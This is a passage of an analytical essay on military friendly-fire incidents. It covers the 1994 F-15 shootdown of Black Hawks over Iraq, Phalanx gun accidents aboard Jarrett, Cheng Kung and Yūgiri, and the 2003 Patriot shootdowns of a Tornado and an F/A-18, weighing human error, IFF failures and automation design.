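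The Airborne Command Element, an officer also aboard the AWACS, had the authority to stop an attack. Pilots had to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, but the two F-15 pilots did not. He knew about the interception anyway. He testified that he was considering whether the Iraqis had set a trap, and that he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly. About a week earlier, another officer in the same role had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an interception. They ignored him at first, and pilots questioned that evening whether he was a "combat player". GAO thought it difficult to say whether a direct report from the pilots would have changed the outcome.

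### A three-second look

The pilots had no consistent IFF reply, so they had to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot told GAO that he was worried about ground fire, hitting the ground and other aircraft. He stayed high for as long as he could, then dropped down and looked for "between 3 and 4 seconds". His wingman, who was farther away, looked for two or three seconds. Each made one pass. The board filmed an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk from various heights and distances, and Andrus concluded that the pilots probably could not have seen the helicopters' markings.

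The outline the pilots saw was misleading because the Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted on small wings, roughly where a Hind carries weapons. None of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training showed these tanks. The Army had supplied the helicopter photographs, all taken from the ground, although a fighter pilot usually sees a helicopter from above. The pilots had practised recognising many aircraft from blurred pictures that imitated a glimpse at high speed, but had received very little training on Army helicopters. The lead pilot checked the silhouettes in a book he carried and decided he had seen Hinds.

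Even if he had been right about the type, he would not have known whose helicopters they were. He told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and that they could have been Syrian or Iranian, but he assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. Leveson and colleagues note that American allies in the area also flew helicopters of this type.

The visual check was therefore not independent of the electronic ones. The pilots made it because the IFF checks had failed, and they already believed that no friendly helicopter could be there. An observer without that belief might have seen the same outline and said he couldn't identify it. This is partly inference, since nobody showed the same view to pilots who were expecting Black Hawks, and they might also have failed to identify the helicopters at that angle and speed. But a poor view should have left the lead pilot in doubt, and his expectations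 help explain why he was confident enough to fire.

The wingman's look was even less independent, because he had already heard the lead pilot call the helicopters Hinds. Asked to confirm this, he answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The board thought the lead pilot could reasonably have taken it as confirmation. Leveson and colleagues report that Scott Snook, who wrote a book on the case, suggested that the pilots' expectations filtered what they heard. The officer who investigated the charges against the wingman thought it more likely that the lead pilot had announced the attack before getting any answer. In either case, the wingman had not identified the helicopters and did not say so. He was also the squadron's commander and an instructor, which may have made his silence more reassuring.

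Before firing, the lead pilot made one more Mode 1 check and again received no reply. This added little, because whatever had caused the earlier checks to fail could also make this one fail. He shot down the rear helicopter and told his wingman to shoot down the other.

### No need to hurry

The helicopters were slow and flying away from the Kurdish security zone. The officer directing the day's mission from the ground told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters could have crossed the 36th parallel. The wingman said in hindsight, "We should have taken another pass".

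These pilots should have been almost certain that the helicopters were Iraqi before firing. Waiting was risky for the crew of the Vincennes, but the pilots risked little more than letting two Iraqi helicopters escape.

Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, who commanded the operation, blamed the F-15 pilots' haste partly on their rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown and all those in Bosnia. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. Other officials also described the rivalry as unusually intense, but Pilkington received a letter of admonition over the shootdown and had an interest in stressing the pilots' role.

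Andrus wrote that the lead pilot had acted within the rules of engagement. Eflein answered that, if so, the rules may have been seriously deficient. Briefings had also simplified the rules, and some pilots did not know that they had to consider the difficulty of identification, possible defectors or an aircraft in distress.

The case is strong evidence that people can misidentify aircraft even in daylight, with time to spare and when not under attack. Extra time helps only when a crew uses it to learn something new, for example by making another pass or asking the AWACS directly about friendly helicopters. The case is much weaker evidence of how often crews make such mistakes. Before the shootdown, the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident.

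### Practical drift and missing controls

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, a lieutenant colonel and himself a victim of friendly fire, tried to explain that long record, among other things. He examined the individuals, the groups and the organisation, and added a mechanism he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". One example is the custom of leaving the helicopters with the en route controller. It saved work and caused no trouble while the helicopters stayed near the border, so nobody had much reason to question it. It became dangerous when they flew deep into the zone and met pilots who were relying on the written rule that fighters went in first.

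Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, and her co-authors began their analysis with the constraints that should have kept the operation safe, such as never firing on a friendly aircraft. They then went up the chain of command, asking at each level who had to enforce the constraints, what those people believed was happening and what information could have corrected them.

Pilkington often flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks and mistakenly thought the AWACS was monitoring them properly. He also flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedule in that squadron's briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received it. This reassured him, but the F-16 squadron was the only fighter squadron that had made a special effort to get the schedule.

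Both accounts describe crews gradually adapting procedures to save effort, but they disagree about some causes. According to Snook, the helicopters were not handed over because a broken computer terminal had separated the two controllers. Leveson and her co-authors replied that en route controllers normally kept the helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side.

Practical drift best explains how competent people can stop following a procedure without feeling that they are taking a risk. It explains less about procedures that never existed, such as rules for handing over helicopters, or about why the two services had bought incompatible radios. Leveson's analysis covers these gaps and explains why senior officers did not notice them. Its weakness is that it finds faults almost everywhere, most of which had been present on many days when nobody was shot down. An Air Combat Command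 official counted more than 130 mistakes, but a count does not show which mattered most. Neither account can settle why the lead pilot fired after a single short look, because the main evidence for his state of mind is his own testimony.

Helicopter pilots testified that they had complained in October 1993 about fighters locking radars onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The Army's helicopters received new radios only after the shootdown. Commanders also added the helicopters' flight times to the daily order and required spoken confirmation of a working Mode 4 reply before any aircraft entered the zone. They had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades so that pilots could recognise the helicopters from above.

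## Phalanx guns firing on friendly forces, 1991 and 1996

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. The US Navy first installed one in 1980, and allied navies bought it too. The crew of Vincennes and the F-15 pilots over Iraq fired after misidentifying aircraft, but a Phalanx in automatic mode can find an object and open fire before anyone on the ship has judged what it is.

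On 25 February 1991, the Phalanx on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy material and hit the battleship USS Missouri. In June 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Nobody died in either incident.

### How the gun selects a target

The gun mount carries a radar that searches around the ship and a computer that evaluates what the radar detects. If the computer classifies an object as a threat, the gun tracks it, fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target and stops. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), this is the only close-in weapon in service that does all of this by itself. In manual mode an operator fires the gun, but only after the computer has classified the target as a threat and recommended firing, so the computer picks the target in this mode too.

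Neither the Navy's fact sheet nor an older one, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, gives the criteria for a threat. A radar measures an object's position and speed, so the evaluation presumably depends on whether the object is fast and heading for the ship. Neither sheet lists an IFF challenge among the gun's steps, but both are short, so this is only weak evidence that the gun does not make one. The design of a later American system, the Ship Self-Defense System, supports the same conclusion. It combines IFF replies with detections from the ship's other sensors before it assigns weapons, including the Phalanx, so at least on ships with that system, identity is checked outside the gun.

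Both sheets list aircraft as well as missiles as intended targets. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship therefore closely resembles what the gun was designed to shoot.

### Why navies accept the risk

The main reason is time. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that the destroyer used its Phalanx in January 2024 to destroy a missile that had come that close. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996) says the Phalanx can fire two seconds after detecting a target, so an operator may have only two seconds to notice a mistake in time to stop the shot.

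A Phalanx that doesn't fire can lead to far more deaths than Jarrett's and Yūgiri's guns caused. An Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*, the aircraft fired from about 12 miles away, which would have given the crew roughly a minute to respond, but their first warning apparently came only seconds before the missile hit. Investigators first asked why the ship's Phalanx had not stopped the missile. The ship also had jamming equipment and decoys, but a source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said there was "not enough time" for them at that range.

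Lack of time alone doesn't justify firing without checking identity. The argument also depends on friendly aircraft staying away, which makes the check unnecessary. The gun covers a small space, and commanders can order their pilots to keep out of it. Anything fast that heads for the ship through that space is then almost certainly hostile. The F-15 pilots made the same inference about the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, but a mile or two around a ship is much easier to keep clear.

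The firing rule given earlier, *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), shows how much depends on keeping friendly forces clear of the gun. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 37 people, as on Stark, and a mistaken shot kills the two men in an A-6. Firing then minimises expected deaths if the chance that the object is an enemy exceeds 2/39, or about 5 per cent. In wartime, with friendly forces clear, the chance is far higher. In an exercise it is zero, because nobody is attacking, but the same object still looks like a threat on the gun's radar.

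Friendly ships and aircraft must also stay out of the space behind the target, because rounds that miss keep going. This requirement is easier to forget, since one can be well outside the area the gun defends and still be in its line of fire.

### Jarrett and Missouri

The battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at it. The crew released flares and chaff, a radar-reflecting material that draws radar-guided missiles off course. The missile passed close behind the ship, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

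Accounts differ on whether Jarrett fired during this attack or later. A Pentagon account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, places the burst during this attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a second alarm that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In this version, another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, reported a probable missile after seeing smoke on shore from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri released chaff again, and it fell between the battleship and Jarrett.

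The later time seems more likely. The War Zone's account names the ships present and explains what caused the alarm. The Pentagon wrote its account to trace who might have been exposed to depleted uranium, which some American ammunition contained, and it relies partly on the memory of Missouri's former executive officer. The War Zone also reports that Jarrett's gun did not fire at the real Silkworm because the missile was out of range. Missouri's four Phalanxes were in automatic mode during that attack but did not fire either.

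If the later time is right, people made the first mistake when they took smoke for a sign of a missile. Jarrett's crew had already put the gun in automatic mode, and Missouri's crew released the chaff. Both decisions made sense for ships expecting a missile. In both accounts, the gun selected the chaff by itself and fired a short burst without anyone ordering it to fire at that moment.

Missouri was two to three miles away. Its former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had slowed enough to bounce off, leaving dents, but one went through thin metal and passed through a guest cabin.

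GulfLINK states that the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. Chaff slows quickly in the air and then drifts with the wind. A gun that looks for fast approaching objects ought to ignore it, which supports GulfLINK's description. But chaff works by giving radar a false target, and the Phalanx aims by radar. The gun may have had a fault, or its criteria may have been too loose to exclude a fresh cloud nearby. It is hard to tell which without a technical inquiry into the burst.

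In either case, the gun misclassified chaff as a threat. It never selected Missouri as a target, so the battleship's identity played no part in the decision. An IFF check would not have prevented the burst, because chaff has no transponder and, like a missile, would not have replied. Restricting Jarrett's gun from firing toward Missouri would have protected the battleship, but it would also have stopped the gun from shooting at a real missile coming from that direction.

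The friendly ship Missouri was in the line of fire, and its crew had put a false target between it and Jarrett, so keeping friendly aircraft away from Jarrett would have made no difference.

### Yūgiri and the A-6

The Yūgiri shootdown happened about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii during RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise. The A-6 approached from the destroyer's left at 700 feet and 340 knots. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew were supposed to identify the aircraft, then find the target behind it and fire live ammunition at the target. The drill tested how quickly they could do this.

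The gun, firing 50 rounds a second, hit the aircraft instead. The engines caught fire and the hydraulics failed. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew picked them up within minutes.

The length of the tow cable determined how long the crew had between the aircraft and the target. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) behind the aircraft. Aviation Safety Network's user-compiled *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009) gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres. But a senior Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 yards long, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996).

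At 340 knots, a target towed 2.5 miles behind the aircraft would pass about 25 seconds after it. With a 100-yard cable, the gap would be half a second, too short for the crew to wait for the aircraft to get clear before firing. The 100-yard figure is therefore probably a mistake. If it was correct, the drill was unsafe regardless of what the destroyer's crew did.

Japanese officials first suspected that the gun had malfunctioned. Tensuke Kobayashi, a navy official, said mechanical trouble might be to blame and the rounds had apparently gone off "when they weren't meant to", according to The Spokesman-Review's *War-Game Accident Downs Plane*. Other officials told reporters that the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the aircraft. They may have meant a special setting for the exercise, since the standard gun is designed to shoot at aircraft.

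Japan's naval chief later rejected the mechanical explanation and blamed the crew, according to Aviation Week's *FRIENDLY-FIRE PROBE CONTINUES*. The Defense Agency's investigation, published that October, found that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). The investigators also faulted the captain for not catching the mistake.

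This finding explains why the gun was free to fire while the aircraft was still in danger, but not why it tracked the aircraft instead of the target, or whether it was in automatic mode. The A-6 was ahead of the target and much larger than the two-metre tube, so a gun searching for fast objects approaching the ship would probably have detected the aircraft first. The officer decided when to fire, and the gun's radar and computer presumably determined what it fired at. The order can fairly be called human error, but that doesn't fully explain the shootdown, because the radar and computer seem to have worked as designed.

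An IFF check could have helped here, because an aircraft with a working transponder can reply and a towed target can't. But the crew already knew that an American aircraft was coming, so they needed to know where it was rather than have a better way of telling it from the target by radio.

The usual safeguard is to keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's range, but this drill sent one through it. Safety then depended on the timing of one radio call and one officer's order. Because the drill was meant to measure speed, that officer also had a reason to hurry, although the published finding does not list this as a cause.

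### An earlier shootdown off Taiwan

A very similar accident had already killed four people on 17 September 1994, when the Phalanx on the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung shot down a civilian Learjet towing a target in a rehearsal for a military exercise. The crew were supposed to fire only after the jet had flown past the ship. The ship's controller radioed "Prepare on top" instead of asking the pilot to report that he had passed. The pilot answered "OK, ready", which the weapons officer took as permission to fire, and the gun fired about four seconds too early.

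The captain had ordered automatic mode because he worried that the crew would otherwise fire too late. He had not posted a lookout on deck to watch the jet, and nobody was using the remote panel with a button for disengaging the gun. The jet's operator had also shortened the tow cable to 10,000 feet because of mountains near the coast. At the jet's speed of 250 knots, this put the target about 24 seconds behind it, rather than the usual 31 to 36. Taiwan's Control Yuan, a government watchdog, censured the military in March 1995. It criticised the crew's failure to use the panel and the navy's decision to have the gun's radar range extended on the day of the exercise.

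Taiwan's investigators blamed a series of human errors, and Japan's investigators reached a similar conclusion two years later. In both drills, a friendly aircraft had to fly within the gun's range, and someone released the gun to fire too soon. Automatic mode increased the danger off Taiwan because, once the gun began to engage, the crew had almost no time to discover that it was tracking the wrong object.

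Newer versions of the Phalanx have cameras. *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's maker, RTX, describes control stations that let operators see and identify a target before engaging it. The US Navy first fitted this version in 1999, three years after the A-6 shootdown. Visibility on the day of the shootdown was about 20 kilometres, so an operator with a camera picture would have had a good chance of recognising a jet. Jarrett's crew might also have noticed a battleship behind the chaff. A camera helps only if someone has time to look at the picture before the gun fires, which is realistic in an exercise or against a slow boat but much less so when a missile is six seconds away.

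## Patriot missiles in the Iraq war, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his aircraft.

The Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles because their screens showed the aircraft as missiles. The Phalanx on USS Jarrett had similarly misclassified a cloud of chaff, but a Phalanx operator has only a second or two to notice a mistake. A Patriot crew could have up to a minute and a headquarters to consult, but the crews still shot down friendly aircraft.

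The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles in the war, but not against aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. No Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, according to US Central Command figures reported by the news agency UPI (2003). In 1991, an order not to fire at aircraft had kept friendly pilots safe from Patriot. The same order would not have prevented either shot in 2003, because the crews did not know they were firing at aircraft.

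### How Patriot came to fire automatically

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to start, its computer would mostly have run the battle. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit, whereas Patriot fires into airspace that friendly aircraft also use.

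John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s. The studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft because the software could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode.

That policy changed in 1991, when Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles gave crews too little time to carry out each step of an engagement themselves, so they switched to automatic mode. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent about the mode. The success was doubtful. UPI reports that the Pentagon first claimed hits on 41 of 42 Scuds, while GAO later estimated the interception rate at about 9 per cent.

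Exercises had also shown the danger to friendly aircraft. UPI cites a thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major, on the 1988 exercise Green Flag. When friendly fighters strayed into Patriot batteries' zones, the batteries "fired on" them half the time if jamming blocked IFF and radio, and 6 per cent of the time if IFF was working. The National Research Council called the level of simulated fratricide unacceptably high in another test, in August 1993, which put fighters and missile batteries in the same airspace.

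In a simulation described in 1995, friendly aircraft that left their expected path did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off it for at least 90. By waiting 60 seconds before firing, crews could have reduced the likelihood of fratricide by 86 per cent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. But this works only for tracks that the crew knows to be aircraft, because the crew cannot wait a minute if the screen shows a missile that will arrive sooner.

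### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time, just after it began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

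The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge, received no reply and fired.

The computer had produced the symbol by comparing the track with criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them once it began to descend. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

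The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying the track, and a real missile would not have replied either, so the crew learned little from the missing reply. McCarthy (2013) applied Leveson's method to the case in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* and found that the battery relied on a single source of identification, the encrypted Mode 4, which failed.

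The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. But investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, and the inquiry ruled out that he had turned the equipment off. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know that their own side could not recognise them and had no reason to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

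The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry found that the missing codes had made the accident more likely. A Mode 1 challenge would have helped only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone, because a transponder that had lost all power could not have answered in any mode.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may explain why the crew had trouble getting IFF codes. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had the voice and data links it lacked. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without working IFF, if they had had a better view of the surrounding airspace.

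According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time available at less than ten seconds. Neither account explains how the time was measured, and the two figures may be counted from different points. The crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery about the track in a minute, but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

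The crew had followed the rules of engagement, so the inquiry criticised the rules, which allowed a battery to fire in self-defence based on a classification that a friendly aircraft could trigger. The inquiry also criticised the training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq.

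Early reports suggested that the dead airmen were at fault. In July 2003, Government Executive wrote that the Tornado had reportedly missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft, but the inquiry found that it had followed the published speed and height procedures. Those procedures were partly at fault, because the route might have been different if it had taken account of the Patriot batteries' positions and the likely arcs of their missiles.

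### An F-16 pilot fires on a battery

Allied pilots quickly came to fear Patriot. Many thought it more dangerous to them than any Iraqi anti-aircraft missile, according to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. When a Patriot radar locked on, some pilots dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called an AWACS crew to have the battery break its lock.

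On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, an F-16 pilot in this position fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but injured no Americans, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A day earlier, another Patriot battery had destroyed the Tornado because the battery's computer misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

The Defense Science Board wrote that the Patriot battery was believed to be an enemy missile system, and the Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know whose radar it was. Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot who said the Army now had one fewer radar to target pilots with. The remark shows that some pilots were angry, but it does not prove that the pilot who fired knew he was attacking Americans.

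It is also unclear whether the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the radar lock as preparation for a launch. UPI repeated a newspaper report that the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the battery in automatic mode, which would have left nobody at the controls to stop a launch. However, pilots reported frequent locks and Patriots hit only two friendly aircraft, so a lock was weak evidence that a missile would follow.

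### False missiles on the screens

Before the invasion, the Army already had evidence that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) described an incident he saw in Kuwait while accompanying a Patriot battalion for the Dallas television station CBS 11. Soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

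False tracks kept appearing. Soldiers said they had never seen anything like them before Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. According to an Army lessons-learned report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had experienced the same problem before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Riggs relied on unnamed sources for events after he left the unit. He writes at one point that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and at another that it appeared as a ballistic missile, while the British inquiry found that the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. His reports of the false tracks are more reliable because he and his colleagues watched them appear.

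### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and select targets, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. UPI quotes a British group captain who told his crews that the Americans had revised Patriot's rules and that there was no danger of the mistake happening again.

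Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq. He and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, where intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks by missiles with chemical warheads.

In Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The newer PAC-3 interceptor uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but White's aircraft was nearby.

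Under the standby rule, the routine order to make a launcher ready released the missile if the battery was in automatic mode and a track had already been selected as a target. In semi-automatic mode, the operator still decides whether to fire after that order. The rule could therefore give a second chance to check the target only if everyone who might give the order knew which mode the batteries were in. According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know or forgot under pressure.

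US Central Command's summary of its investigation differs on two important points. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook White's aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. Their agreement made everyone more confident. In this version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, rather than just preparation for one.

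Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, but he later described a false track, perhaps after further analysis. Central Command did not explain how anyone could mistake a jet's radar profile for that of a much faster missile, but if interference created the track, the jet did not have to resemble a missile. Riggs's sources also said that the command post displayed a ballistic missile and a separate unknown object, which fits a false track near a real aircraft.

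Central Command's version better explains why two batteries reported the same missile, unless the interference affected both radars. None of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, according to Riggs, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen, whereas the Vincennes investigators could. The false track seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence is inconclusive.

Riggs's sources agree with Hawley about the order to fire. They said that an officer at the command post told the battery to bring up its launchers and that this started an automatic launch of two missiles. They also said the operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The missiles left before anyone could check. If the track was false, the speed shown might still have looked like a missile's.

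About 100 miles further south, the F/A-18 flown by White's fellow pilot changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile on another battery's screen. That battery was ordered to launch, but its officers were farther from the apparent target and had more time, so they examined the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the screen of the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery lost contact with the command post and was authorised to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the screen and held fire. Riggs's accounts of these episodes rely on unnamed sources, but they suggest that crews could catch such errors when they had time or a fresh reason for doubt.

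An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. UPI reported that Patriot had a command for destroying a missile in flight, so stopping it was technically possible. But White radioed that he had seen two missiles only about six seconds before he died, which left almost no time for his warning to reach an Army battery. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

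### Transponder, software or training?

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command said that a failed transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify the Tornado it shot down. Central Command also said that the Patriot crew had fired in what it believed was self-defence, had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

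The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. But it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, aircraft routing and the instructions to aircrews. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, also finds no single cause.

Several of these factors were necessary for the accident, so it is more useful to ask which would lead to another accident if left unfixed than which was the real cause. Repairing one type of transponder would have protected Tornados, but not aircraft with a different fault or aircraft that happened to be near a false track. Central Command's account is accurate but incomplete, and its emphasis makes the loss look more like an equipment failure than it was.

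The Defense Science Board looked at both shootdowns and the F-16 incident and identified three shortfalls. It warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

The board's first criticism was that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". The same thing had happened in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot fire units, up to 40 of them American and 22 from four other countries. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a death.

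The board also found that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share information nearly as well as people assumed. They lacked the communication links and a reliable way to tell whether two sensors were tracking the same object. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Tornado case supports this finding, although the F/A-18 case shows that links between systems can also spread a mistake.

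Finally, the board thought that Patriot's software, displays and operating methods were suited to heavy missile attacks, where largely automatic operation made sense. In Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The board called for operators to have more control.

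The Army calculated its fratricide rate per engagement rather than per sortie. US units made 11 Patriot engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so the Army put the rate at 18 per cent. This prompted Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, to ask for a study of how the crews worked.

### Hawley's explanation

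Hawley led that study in 2004. Vane wanted it to explain why the shootdowns had been almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct them again. He described a crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and worried that operators did not take in what their displays showed.

Hawley attributes the failures to problems that began well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully correct this, and the Army did not include it in training or procedures. Everyone assumed, without testing it, that operators would catch the errors. As the developers automated more tasks, operators were left with whatever the software could not do. Their job had also changed from controlling engagements to supervising a machine, which required different skills.

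After 1991, the Army's culture discouraged Patriot crews from checking the system's identifications. Crews learned to trust the system "without question" and to believe that it would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. Repeated drills taught them to perform the steps quickly but gave them little practice in deciding whether the system was wrong. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own investigators wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

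This account fits the British findings about training and classification. It also explains why the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado took a missing IFF reply as confirmation of a threat. However, Hawley had an interest in this account, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns supported his warning. Some of his evidence comes from classified reports that outsiders cannot check. He acknowledged that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than their number or timing.

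Blind trust in the Patriot system explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The latter, which killed White, followed weeks of false missile tracks, so the battalion knew that its screens could be wrong. According to Riggs's sources, this track looked different from the earlier false ones, and the system showed it heading straight for the battery. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it. Checking the track would have required information from outside the shared system, and the operators believed they had only seconds. In Hawley's account, at least, the tactical director did not trust the system to fire by itself and did not intend to let it.

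The tactical director misunderstood how the system would respond to his order. Training could have helped with that too, but crews also needed controls that made the effect of each order obvious, not just urging to be more sceptical.

### New controls and old problems

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, first took away their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval, so Hawley thought the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Patriot fired no more missiles, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that it had to stop. As of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

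According to Trench Art, commanders also banned fully automatic firing and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF modes, which were more reliable. An enemy can imitate these modes more easily, but the risk was small because no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

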